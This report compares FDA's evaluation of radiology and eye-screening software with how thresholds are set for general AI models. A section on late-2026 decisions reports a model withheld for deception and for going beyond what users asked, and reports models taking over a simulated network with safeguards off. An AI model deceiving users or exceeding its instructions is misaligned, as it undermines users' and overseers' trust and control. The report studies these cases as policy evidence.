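The maker first collects stored images from patients who fit the intended use, preferably consecutive patients from several hospitals, and keeps them separate from the training images. A set of 240 ordinary screening mammograms would probably include only one cancer, so the maker adds many more cancer cases. It then needs a reference standard, the correct answer for each case. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, but showing that a woman did not have cancer usually takes a later examination that is also clear. Experts who determine these answers should not also be readers in the study, because they would already know the cases.

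The maker next chooses a reading order. In a sequential design, the radiologist rates an image, sees the software's marks and immediately rates it again. This suits a device like ImageChecker, but the radiologist also gets extra time and a second look, either of which might reveal a cancer without the software's help. A radiologist who knows that help is coming may also make less effort on the first rating, which makes the software look better. As a remedy, FDA suggests withholding the marks for a random share of cases and telling the radiologist which ones only after the first rating.

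A crossover design suits software that shows its marks from the start. In the first session, each radiologist reads half the cases with marks and half without. After a washout period of at least four weeks, meant to let memories of the images fade, the radiologist reads all the cases again the other way round. Because each session includes both kinds of reading, a radiologist who is tired or unusually careful that day affects both about equally. The study also randomises the order of the cases.

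For each case, the radiologist decides whether to recall the patient and gives a suspicion rating, for example from 0 to 100. In this invented example, one radiologist reads four cancers and five healthy cases:

| Reading | Ratings of the four cancers | Ratings of the five healthy cases | Pairs ranked correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without marks | 90, 70, 40, 20 | 60, 50, 30, 15, 10 | 15 of 20 | 0.75 |
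| With marks | 90, 70, 40, 55 | 60, 50, 45, 15, 10 | 16 of 20 | 0.80 |

There are 20 ways to pair a cancer with a healthy case, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the cancer has the higher rating. The software marked the fourth cancer, and the radiologist raised its rating from 20 to 55, which put two more pairs in the right order. The software also marked a healthy case, and the radiologist raised its rating from 30 to 45, which put one pair in the wrong order. The net gain is one pair out of 20, which raises the AUC by 0.05.

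Now suppose three more radiologists read the same nine cases and their AUCs change by 0, 0 and 0.15. The average gain for the four is still 0.05, but one radiologist accounts for three-quarters of it. If the maker had recruited someone else in that radiologist's place, the average gain could have been close to zero.

The choice of cases matters just as much. Without the fourth cancer, the first radiologist would have ranked 13 of 15 pairs correctly unaided and 12 of 15 with the marks. The software would have looked harmful, because the AUC would have fallen from 0.87 unaided to 0.80 aided.

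The analysis therefore has to treat both the readers and the cases as samples from larger populations. With *R* readers and *C* cases, the variance of the average gain is roughly

*a*/*R* + *b*/*C* + *d*/(*R* × *C*)

where *a* reflects how much the benefit differs between readers, *b* how much it differs between cases, and *d* everything else, including readers' own inconsistency. Recruiting 100 radiologists for the same nine cases would nearly eliminate the first and last terms but leave the middle one unchanged. An analysis that counted every reading as an independent observation would greatly overstate how much the study had shown.

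### FDA's guidance for makers

FDA took 16 years to get from the workshop to final guidance for radiology. After advisory panel meetings in 2008 and 2009 and a draft in October 2009, FDA (2012) announced two documents in July 2012. One covers what a 510(k) application should contain, including standalone tests, and the other covers reader studies. The current version of the second, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), is only advice, but makers can use it to meet the binding special controls for CADe.

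As with Pap smears, FDA wants the whole plan in advance, including the maker's criteria for success. The guidance sets no minimum gain. It recommends an ROC measure such as the AUC as the main result, with sensitivity and specificity alongside. Sensitivity and specificity should come from the radiologists' actual recall decisions, because the AUC can rise without changing which patients are recalled. For example, if a radiologist recalls patients rated above 50, raising a cancer's rating from 20 to 40 can improve the AUC even though the patient still isn't recalled.

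The comparison is usually with a radiologist reading alone. For software that acts as a second reader, FDA also allows a comparison with two clinicians reading each case, which is a harder test. In its 2002 summary for Second Look, another mammography program, FDA noted that double reading raises sensitivity by 5% to 15% but that few clinics do it. Software can therefore improve on normal American practice and still help less than a second radiologist would.

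The special controls also require results for important subgroups, but FDA does not expect each subgroup to be large enough for a statistically significant result unless the manufacturer makes a claim about that subgroup. This keeps studies affordable, but the subgroup results can reveal only large failures. If a study has 20 cancers of one type and a reader finds 16, the sensitivity is 80%, give or take about 18 percentage points.

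A maker may add difficult cases to its study, which FDA calls a stress test. FDA encourages this because it shows how the software performs in important subgroups and lets the study use fewer cases. But if the software helps most on difficult cases, the measured gain will be larger than in ordinary use. FDA advises against choosing cases based on how the software performed on them.

The most detailed advice concerns reusing test cases. Good cases are expensive, so a maker will want to test each new version on the same ones. Developers can then tune the software to those cases by keeping whatever scores well, even if they never train on them. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions, and the chance errors in their measured AUCs are independent, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The version with the highest score will on average appear almost 0.04 better than it is.

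FDA prefers new cases for any new or retrained algorithm. A maker that wants to reuse old ones should:

- draw them at random from a larger collection that keeps growing, and limit how often it uses each case;
- let developers see only summary results, and log every use of the data;
- recruit new readers for each study;
- report results separately for the cases it has used before and those it has not.

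If the software does much better on the old cases than on the new ones, the company has probably tuned it to the test. Developers of general AI models could likewise compare a model's scores on their regular benchmarks with its scores on questions they have never used.

### What three submissions found

MammoScreen, a deep-learning program, marks suspicious findings on mammograms and scores each one while the radiologist reads. Its reader study included 14 radiologists and 240 cases, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA records. The table compares MammoScreen with its predicate device and with AccuDetect, which the FDA approved in 2013 after a study described in Innolitics' *PARASCRIPT ACCUDETECT 6.1.0*.

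| Program | AUC without software | AUC with software | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MammoScreen | 0.769 | 0.798 | 0.028 |
| MammoScreen's predicate | 0.866 | 0.887 | 0.021 |
| AccuDetect | 0.914 | 0.930 | 0.016 |

With MammoScreen, readers rated a cancer as more suspicious than a healthy case about 80 times in 100, compared with 77 without it. The reported gain doesn't exactly match the subtraction because of rounding. If the software made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 3.5% of the time. The effect is probably real, but it is small enough that choosing the best of 20 versions on a reused test set could have produced it.

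The unaided scores differ far more than the gains do. Radiologists reading without software scored 0.769 in one study and 0.914 in another, most likely because the studies used different cases and readers. The three devices therefore can't be ranked by their gains or final scores. MammoScreen had the largest gain, but its readers had the lowest final score. FDA accepted its performance as comparable to its predicate's, but ranking the three would require a study with the same readers and cases.

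AccuDetect also shows why a standalone score is a poor guide to usefulness. Alone, the software found 87.3% of cancers in a set of 300 cases. The 12 radiologists in its reader study found 91.9% without the software and 93.4% with it, and their specificity rose from 65.5% to 70.3%. The standalone test and the reader study used different sets of cases, so the comparison is rough. But an aid that is less sensitive than its user can still help if it catches some of the cancers the user misses.

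### How a study changes the way people read

Without the software, AccuDetect's readers recalled about a third of the healthy women in the study. In R2's clinics, radiologists recalled about 8% of all women screened. Harder cases may explain some of the difference. But radiologists in a study can also guess that it contains unusually many cancers, and FDA warns that this may change how they read. They also know that their decisions won't cause any patient to have an unnecessary biopsy or a late diagnosis.

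In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) compared nine radiologists' readings of screening mammograms in the clinic with their readings of the same images in a laboratory reader study. The radiologists performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another. Accuracy figures from reader studies are therefore not good estimates of radiologists' accuracy at work.

Defenders of the method can reply that it is meant to measure the difference the software makes. If the laboratory makes radiologists worse by the same amount with and without the marks, the measured difference will still be correct. Zahniser made this argument for having two groups in a trial, and it holds for anything that affects both groups equally.

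It doesn't work for reactions to the marks themselves. A program like AccuDetect makes about 1.7 false marks per four-image examination. If half of the 240 cases in a study are cancers, about one mark in five will be correct. In ordinary screening, with five cancers per thousand women, about one in 390 will be. A radiologist may learn to take the marks seriously during the study and to ignore them after a few months in a clinic, in which case the study would overstate the benefit. The study could also understate it, if the software mostly catches lapses of attention and radiologists have fewer of those when they know they are being studied.

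A trial in ordinary practice would avoid these problems, but it would have to be very large. A company that randomly assigned women to aided or unaided reading would need about 325 cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming an improvement from 80% to 88% of cancers found. At five cancers per thousand women, that is 130,000 women in total, and the company would have to follow them for a year or more to learn which cancers the radiologists had missed. If radiologists read every mammogram both ways, about 24,000 women might be enough, assuming that radiologists found 9% of the cancers only with the marks and 1% only without them. A trial that counted deaths from breast cancer would have to be much larger still.

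For this reason, FDA accepts enriched reader studies as a substitute. This is reasonable when deciding whether a low-risk aid may go on sale, since the alternative would often be no reader study at all. But a reader study cannot show whether the benefit lasts once radiologists use the marks routinely, and later results from ordinary mammography practice were disappointing.

### People working with general AI models

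The same reasoning applies to general AI models whenever the concern is what a person can do with one. A model's score on a biology exam is a standalone result. A human-uplift study, the counterpart of a reader study, compares how well people perform a task with and without the model.

People's own impressions are a poor substitute for such a comparison. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers work on 246 real tasks and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed remains relevant.

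The researchers assigned tasks at random because programmers cannot fix the same bug twice. A crossover design, in which each person works both with and without the aid, is possible in radiology because a radiologist can forget a mammogram in four weeks. Somebody who has learned a laboratory technique with a model's help will not unlearn it, so uplift studies often have to compare different people, which takes many more participants than a crossover design.

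Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work that mimics the steps for making a virus, using either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Success was so rare that the main comparison had little statistical power, much like a screening trial in which few women have cancer. The individual steps were more informative. For example, 69% of people with language models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, although chance could still explain that gap.

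A small, noisy study usually counts against a CAD maker, which has to show that its software makes a difference. The same kind of study helps a developer who wants to show that a model is not dangerous, because it is more likely to find no difference. The evaluator should therefore report the largest uplift that the data cannot rule out. In the virus study, that is roughly six percentage points on the main measure, which would nearly double the novices' success rate.

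## Who sets the pass mark

Someone has to decide whether the figure from a reader study or standalone test is good enough. For CAD, Congress set a general standard, FDA chooses the comparison and the type of evidence, the maker proposes the numbers needed to pass, and FDA accepts or refuses them. The developer of a general AI model still makes nearly all of these decisions itself.

### How FDA and the makers divide the work

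The legal standard sets no numerical threshold. It requires "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective, a phrase that FDA (2020) repeated when it placed triage software in class II. Under federal regulations, an effective device gives "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. A maker could defend many different sensitivities under that wording.

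FDA narrows the choice by recommending what to compare the software with, usually clinicians reading unaided but sometimes the predicate device. The maker then writes the success criteria and justifies the number of cases and readers. FDA advises makers to send it the protocol before starting the study. A maker that doesn't may pay for the study before learning that FDA disagrees with its pass mark. FDA's 1994 advice on devices that read Pap smears likewise named no minimum sensitivity.

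The maker also chooses the device's cut-off, so a pass mark for sensitivity alone would be useless, because a maker could reach 100% by choosing a cut-off that flags everybody. In the earlier invented example, cut-offs of 50 and 20 both miss a mark of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, but one in between would probably meet it. Some makers would like to decide more, and the radiology software company Harrison.ai has proposed that makers also judge device risk.

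### Better than unaided readers

The usual pass mark for software that helps clinicians is that they do better with it than without it. QuantX, the first CADx program, met this mark. According to Innolitics, 19 readers assessed 111 breast MRI cases, and their average AUC rose from 0.7055 unaided to 0.7575 with the software. The p-value was 0.0408, just under the conventional limit of 0.05.

The mark required only a gain greater than zero. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.002 to 0.10 for QuantX's gain, so the true benefit could be substantial or almost nothing. A maker can also pass with a smaller gain by running a larger study. This kind of mark is still attractive because it compares the software with what would happen if the hospital didn't buy it. To exclude trivial benefits, FDA could require the lower end of the interval to exceed some minimum gain, but someone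 would have to choose that minimum.

### No worse than current practice

Software that saves time or widens access can be worth having even if it is no more accurate than current practice. Its maker can try to show that any loss of accuracy is within a stated margin, which statisticians call demonstrating non-inferiority. To do this, the maker calculates a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy and checks that even the unfavourable end lies within the margin.

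The choice of margin can decide whether a device passes. In the ThinPrep Imaging System trial, the interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from −1.1 to +12.6 percentage points for high-grade lesions and from −5.0 to +4.0 for low-grade lesions or worse. The system would have passed for high-grade lesions but failed for the broader group with a margin of two points, and passed for both with a margin of six.

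Margins can also add up when each new device is compared with the one before it as its predicate. If five successive devices are each two points less sensitive than their predecessor, the fifth is ten points less sensitive than the original, even though each one passed. When IDx updated its eye-screening software to version 2.3, it compared the results with version 2.0's, and Innolitics found no stated numerical threshold. The new version scored slightly higher, with a sensitivity of 87.7% against 87.4%.

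### Above a fixed floor

The simplest mark to describe is a fixed floor, such as a sensitivity of at least 85%. But a test covers only a sample of patients, so the maker usually has to show that the lower end of the confidence interval is above the floor. One common formula for that lower bound, the Wilson formula, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share of diseased cases that the software found, *n* is the number of diseased cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

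Suppose the software finds 90 of 100 diseased cases. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 82.6%, so the software fails if the minimum is 85%. If it finds 360 of 400, the measured sensitivity is still 90%, but the lower bound is about 86.7% and the software passes.

| Cases found | Measured sensitivity | 95% lower bound | Result against an 85% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
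| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82.6% | Fails |
| 360 of 400 | 90% | 86.7% | Passes |

Under this rule, uncertainty counts against the maker. Software with a true sensitivity of 90% has about a one-in-three chance of passing a test with 100 diseased cases, because it must find at least 92 of them. With 400 cases, the chance is about 86%. Software whose true sensitivity is exactly 85% will rarely pass either test.

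The formula does not determine where to put the floor. One way to choose it is to start from the risk that patients and doctors would accept. FDA (2025) published a tool called DxGoals that does this calculation, with a skin test for penicillin allergy as an example. Among patients whose records list the allergy, 5.1% would react to the related drug amoxicillin. Suppose doctors would give the drug if a negative skin test brought the risk below 0.5%. The odds of a reaction must then fall from 0.0537 (5.1 divided by 94.9) to below 0.0050, so a negative result must multiply the odds by less than 0.094. That factor equals (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. If the test's specificity is 90%, its sensitivity must be above about 91.5%.

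A floor chosen this way rests on an explicit judgement about acceptable risk, which people can dispute without knowing statistics. The floor also depends on how common the disease is, so the same test can be good enough for one group of patients and not for another.

### IDx-DR and its two sets of numbers

IDx-DR is autonomous eye-screening software that tells a primary care clinic whether a patient with diabetes has more than mild damage to the retina and should see an eye specialist. It needed a minimum level of performance because there are no aided readers to compare with unaided ones.

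*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. Ten primary care clinics enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of eye damage. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. A professional photographer took more detailed images of the same patients, and three readers at a specialist centre graded those images by majority vote to provide the reference standard.

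The paper reports that the software exceeded its goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. However, to succeed, the trial only had to rule out a true sensitivity below 75% and a true specificity below 77.5%. The higher figures were the alternative hypotheses, the performance that the researchers assumed when they calculated how many patients they needed.

The software found 173 of the 198 patients with the disease. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated its sensitivity at 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial therefore showed that the true sensitivity was above 75%, but not that it was above 85%. Showing that would have required finding about 180 of the 198. Specificity was 90.7%, and the lower bound of its confidence interval was 88.3%, above both figures.

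FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, calls 85% and 82.5% "performance thresholds". The term is correct for the measured results but misleading for the lower bounds, which had their own pass marks. A pass mark is incomplete unless it is clear whether it applies to the measured result or the lower bound. For sensitivity, the two pass marks differed by ten percentage points.

The trial also left out forty patients who had no complete grading from the specialist centre. Abràmoff and colleagues calculate that if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. By their analysis, that would still have passed the 75% test, but it is below 85%.

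Neither document derives the pass marks from an acceptable rate of missed disease. FDA's summary explains only that they reflect expected enrolment and regulatory requirements set in advance. In the trial, 24% of patients had the disease. If the software exactly met the 85% and 82.5% marks, about one in 19 patients who received a reassuring result would have the disease. If only 12% of patients had the disease, the figure would be about one in 40.

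FDA had reasons to accept errors at this rate. The disease progresses slowly, so another screening may catch what the first one missed. A false alarm leads to an eye examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway. The alternative was also poor. Fewer than half of people with diabetes get eye examinations as often as recommended, and in earlier studies ophthalmologists had found only 33%, 34% and 73% of such disease when judged by the same grading scale. The same floor would be much harder to defend for a device that looks for strokes, because catching a missed stroke at a screening the next year would be too late to help the patient.

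The single sensitivity figure also gives every miss the same weight. IDx-DR found 37 of the 38 patients whose disease threatened their sight, so 24 of its 25 misses were less urgent cases. If most of the misses had been urgent cases, the software would have met the same mark but been far more dangerous.

The test also affects how hard a pass mark is to meet. A nearly identical version of the software had scored 97% on a laboratory set of images, ten points higher than in the clinics. The laboratory images were probably better, and the experts who supplied the right answers saw only the pictures given to the software. A regulator that set the pass mark but let the maker choose the test would have very little control.

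IDx paid for the trial, and its researchers designed it with advice from FDA on the endpoints and statistics. To limit the company's influence after that, a contractor locked the software before the trial and held the images and results until the data were final. IDx therefore could not adjust its product to the patients or stop the trial early when the results looked good.

### How the next maker chose its floors

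When FDA authorised IDx-DR, it also wrote the special controls for later products of that type. These controls list the measures a maker must report, such as sensitivity, specificity and their confidence intervals, but set no minimum for any, so the next maker still had to propose its own minimums.

AEYE Health did so for AEYE-DS, a competing product, according to Innolitics, which draws on the company's 510(k) summary. The lower bound had to be at least 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. These thresholds most likely came from IDx-DR, whose lower bounds round to the same whole numbers. If so, the second device's pass mark was the first device's result, including any effect of luck and sample size on that result.

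| Device | Diseased patients found | Sensitivity, lower bound | Healthy patients cleared | Specificity, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 173 of 198 | 81.9% | 556 of 621 | 86.9% |
| AEYE-DS, one image per eye | 53 of 57 | 83.3% | 370 of 405 | 88.2% |
| AEYE-DS, two images per eye | 54 of 57 | 85.6% | 359 of 405 | 85.2% |

With one image per eye, AEYE-DS barely passed. If it had missed one more of the 57 diseased patients, the lower bound would have dropped to about 81.1% and the trial would have failed. AEYE has since published more data, from three trials with over 1,200 patients, in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026).

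AEYE-DS missed the specificity floor when it used two images per eye. The company argued that the only consequence was some unnecessary referrals, that sensitivity was even higher than with one image, and that most users would choose the simpler method anyway. FDA cleared the device for both methods in November 2022.

FDA's decision was probably reasonable, because the two-image test was a secondary part of the study and its measured specificity of 88.6% was close to IDx-DR's 89.5%. But it means that a CAD pass mark is only part of the evidence FDA weighs, and a maker that misses one can still persuade the agency. The public summary includes the floor, the result and the company's excuse, so outsiders can judge whether FDA was too lenient.

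### Triage software and a number from FDA

Makers test triage software mainly on its own, according to RAPS. FDA's product code for software that prioritises images with suspicious lesions describes effective triage as an AUC above 0.95. Saige-Q, a program for mammograms, met this mark with an AUC of 0.966 on ordinary digital mammograms and 0.985 on three-dimensional ones, according to Innolitics.

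ContaCT, the first triage device, would have failed to meet this pass mark. Innolitics reports that in a test on 300 brain scans, half of them with a blocked artery, ContaCT had an AUC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%. It also met an accuracy goal set beforehand, but Innolitics doesn't give the figure. ContaCT's benefit was speed: in 44 cases it correctly flagged, the notification took 7.3 minutes on average, compared with 58.7 minutes in ordinary care. Although ContaCT falls under a different product code, FDA's *510(k) Summary* for cmTriage, another mammogram program, lists it as the predicate. FDA thus asks for a higher AUC from this group of products than their original predicate achieved.

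cmTriage took one of its floors from radiologists. Its maker used a national benchmark of screening performance in which the low end of the range for radiologists' sensitivity was 80.7%. The software's sensitivity was 86.9%, with a lower bound of 83.6%, according to Innolitics. This floor is easier to justify than a round number because it comes from what patients already receive. The comparison is still rough, since the radiologists and the software did not read the same mammograms.

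A maker can influence whether its device reaches FDA's figure of 0.95, because the AUC depends heavily on how difficult the test cases are and the maker chooses those cases. A high AUC also doesn't show that a radiologist will open an urgent image any earlier, so an outside body can make a pass mark more consistent without making it more relevant to patients.

### Developers' thresholds for general AI models

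Most thresholds for general AI models come from developers' frontier safety frameworks, which name the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and describe the level at which it will add safeguards or stop. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" and a "Critical" level for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. One way a model can reach the Critical level for cyberattacks is by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. The definition includes no success rate, number of attempts or margin of error. OpenAI's staff assess whether a model has reached a level, and its leadership decides what to do.

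Unlike a CAD floor, these thresholds are ones the developer usually hopes to stay below. The figure to check is therefore the upper end of the confidence interval, as with uplift studies. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, using a one-sided 95% bound. After 100 straight failures, the bound is 3%. A developer would need 59 straight failures to show a success rate below 5%.

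A developer can also change its own rules. Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell short of what a model required. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and critics cited that decision in a November statement calling the company unsafe. A serious argument for the change is that stopping alone may achieve little if less careful competitors carry on. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. But a threshold that depends on competitors' behaviour gives the public much less assurance than one that depends on the risk.

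### What the laws require

Recent laws require developers to have thresholds but mostly let them choose what those thresholds are. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to health, safety or society. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Under the code, a developer defines measurable risk tiers, justifies how it decides that a risk is acceptable, and allows a safety margin for uncertainty. It sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission does not approve models before release, but since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, fine developers, and restrict or withdraw a model.

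California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It does not set an acceptable probability for such an event, so a developer with a lax threshold can comply by publishing and following it.

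New York came closer to setting a standard. Its legislature passed a bill in 2025, the RAISE Act, that would have barred a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable risk" is about as vague as "reasonable assurance", but a regulator or a court could have given it a meaning case by case, as FDA did. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the act close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027.

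Governments have also set up institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that test models and advise developers. These institutes have expertise and no stake in a model's sales, but they cannot block a release.

### Two decisions from late 2026

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without asking for further directions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling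 tasks without human help.

This is good evidence that a developer can reject its own product despite the commercial cost. OpenAI also acted quickly, on the basis of its own tests, over behaviour for which no law had set a limit. But it did not publish a numerical pass mark or the model's score, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra missed narrowly or badly, or whether GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, would have passed the same tests. The public knows far more about the decision on AEYE's two-image test, which went on sale despite missing its mark.

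In the second case, an outside body, the UK AI Security Institute, did the testing. On December 1, 2026, it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Both OpenAI models took over Zero Energy without human help in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and used no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

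The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" cyber rating for the two models. Independent confirmation of a rating is valuable, but OpenAI had already released both models, and nobody had agreed beforehand what a perfect score on this range should mean for a release. The evaluation was close to a standalone test because it measured what the models can do with the safeguards off. The risk to the public also depends on how well the safeguards work and how real defenders respond.

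### How to divide the work for general AI

Developers have strong arguments for setting their own marks, since they know their models best and can act faster than a regulator. After receiving the applications, FDA took 89 days to authorise IDx-DR and 199 days to authorise AEYE-DS. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so a review of either length would have taken longer than the planned gap between the two models.

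The case against letting developers set their own pass mark is that they gain from passing. A company under pressure to launch can choose an easy test, interpret an ambiguous result generously or revise the threshold. It can do this in good faith, because the people who decide have often spent months building the model. An outside body doesn't gain from a pass, but it may be too cautious, because people tend to blame it for harm from a product it allowed and seldom for the benefits it delayed.

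The CAD record suggests that the regulator and the company can share the work. FDA influenced the endpoints, statistics and design of IDx's trial, and left the company to propose and justify the rest. FDA did not need to understand the software better than IDx did. Much of this happened before the trial, so it did not depend on a fast review at the end.

For general AI, a legislature could name the harms and state in general terms how much risk is tolerable. An outside body could then choose the outcome measure, the comparison and the test conditions, including whether the safeguards are on and how many attempts the model gets. It would also decide whether a threshold applies to the measured result or to the end of the confidence interval. The developer would propose the threshold and the version it wants to release, and the outside body would accept or refuse the proposal before testing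 began. A contractor could hold the locked model and the results, as in the IDx-DR trial. A developer that missed the threshold could still argue for release, but would have to publish its argument.

The parties could agree on these terms once for a series of models, which would answer much of the objection about speed. IDx did something similar when it gave FDA a protocol stating how large a change to its software would require a new submission. This arrangement would be useful even if the developer kept the final decision on release, though some proposals would let a government block it.

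The biggest obstacle is that nobody has agreed on what to compare a model with. A CAD maker can use the unaided radiologist as the baseline. For a model that might help someone build a weapon, the baseline could be a person using only the internet, a person using older models, or a person using the best model already available. The last is the most realistic measure of what one release adds, but it allows the same drift as a chain of predicate devices. If each release is allowed to raise attackers' success rate by two percentage points, ten releases could raise it by 20. A comparison with people who have no AI would prevent that drift, but almost any capable model might eventually fail it, including one that adds nothing to what criminals can already get.

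General AI also lacks an agreed outcome measure. A biopsy can confirm cancer, but whether a model shows "high levels of deception" depends on the tasks, who judges the answers and what counts as deceiving. The DxGoals calculation needs a base rate and an acceptable risk, but there is no reliable base rate for attacks that a model makes possible. Cybersecurity is the most promising place to start, because a simulated break-in either succeeds or fails and human experts can attempt the same network under the same conditions. An institute could run that comparison now and ask developers to state, before the next model arrives, which result would stop them from releasing it.

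## How manufacturers' claims were checked

A company can exaggerate what its product does even when the product has met its pass mark. FDA therefore controls what makers say about their devices as well as which devices they may sell. In the 1990s, the makers of Pap smear products fought over each other's claims in press releases, letters and lawsuits. The record of that fight shows what FDA can catch by controlling claims and what it misses.

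### Approval for a stated use

FDA approves a device for the intended use in the maker's application, because the maker's evidence covers only that use. eCFR's *Postapproval Requirements* prohibits anyone from labeling or advertising a device with premarket approval in a way that is inconsistent with the conditions in its approval order. For example, FDA had approved PAPNET for rereading smears that a person had already called negative, so Neuromedical could advertise it for that purpose but not for the first reading. The rule does not restrict doctors, who may generally use a device in other ways.

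A manufacturer that wants to make a stronger claim must file a supplement, a request to change an existing approval, with supporting evidence. The evidence usually comes from a new study, but a new analysis of existing data can be enough. In May 1996, FDA approved Cytyc's ThinPrep, which spreads cells in a thin layer, as an alternative to the ordinary Pap smear. According to *FDA approves claims for ThinPrep Pap test* (1997), the agency later re-examined the clinical data at Cytyc's request and let the company claim that ThinPrep was significantly more effective.

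A true statement can also break the rules because of what it leaves out. FDA guidance on misbranding warns that omitting certain consequences from a label may deceive people as much as making extravagant claims.

According to MDT (2006), a trade magazine, FDA regulates advertising only for "restricted" devices, a status it can give a device in its PMA approval order or by regulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the general law against deceptive advertising, handles the rest. The FTC probably oversees advertising for many of today's CAD products, which mostly come to market through 510(k), although FDA still regulates their labels and instructions.

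### PAPNET against AutoPap

Neuromedical's only product was PAPNET, NeoPath's was AutoPap, and the two companies wanted the same customers. A federal court ruling on a patent dispute between them put the price of a PAPNET reading at $35 to $45 per slide and an AutoPap reading at about $5 (*Neuromedical Systems, Inc. v. NeoPath, Inc*, Keenan, 1998). Neuromedical therefore had to convince people that PAPNET found far more. It set out to reach 30,000 gynaecologists and other doctors, and planned to advertise directly to women.

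NeoPath was the first company that FDA challenged. On September 6, 1995, it issued a press release that compared the sensitivity of the two devices. It retracted the statements on February 9, 1996, because FDA had determined that this was "an unfair comparison", The Gray Sheet reported. NeoPath added that it had not meant to suggest that anyone had attempted a direct comparison. The companies had tested their devices on different slides and against different alternatives, so their results could not show which device was more sensitive. FDA secured the retraction, but investors and laboratories had five months to act on the original release.

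Neuromedical's chief executive, Mark Rutenberg, told In Vivo that PAPNET could raise the detection of abnormal smears by up to 30%, while AutoPap would raise it by only 2% to 4%. He also called AutoPap half as sensitive as manual rescreening, which was not far from NeoPath's own results. In a trial on 12,000 slides, AutoPap found 34% of all the abnormal slides that people had missed and more than 50% of those with definite lesions, measured against a manual rereading of every negative slide. But Rutenberg's comparison left out that AutoPap was meant to send only 10% to 20% of slides back to a technician, which is much less work than rereading them all. NeoPath complained that Neuromedical had spread misrepresented data among investors, at one point causing NeoPath's share price to fall. In a formal letter, it demanded that Neuromedical verify its accusations or stop making them.

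The College of American Pathologists, a professional body, objected to Neuromedical's promotion for another reason. In February 1996 it wrote to FDA that the company was exaggerating how often laboratories misread smears, to scare women into asking for PAPNET. The college feared that women would decide the Pap test did not work and stop having it. This concern was reasonable, because most women who died of cervical cancer had not had a Pap test for at least five years. The college's members also had an interest in the matter, since they ran the laboratories whose mistakes Neuromedical was advertising. FDA Consumer (1996), the agency's magazine for the public, described the new devices favourably but told readers that no rescreening system could find cells that were not on the slide, and that the most important step was to get screened.

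A month later, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee, a federal committee that advised on laboratory standards, questioned both companies. According to its *Summary Report* (1996), one member asked whether Neuromedical claimed that PAPNET was more accurate than manually rereading every negative smear. Laurie Mango, who represented Neuromedical, answered that the company had predicted this from data on the routine rereading of 10% of negative smears. The member replied that Neuromedical should not make the claim unless it had compared PAPNET with a full manual rereading.

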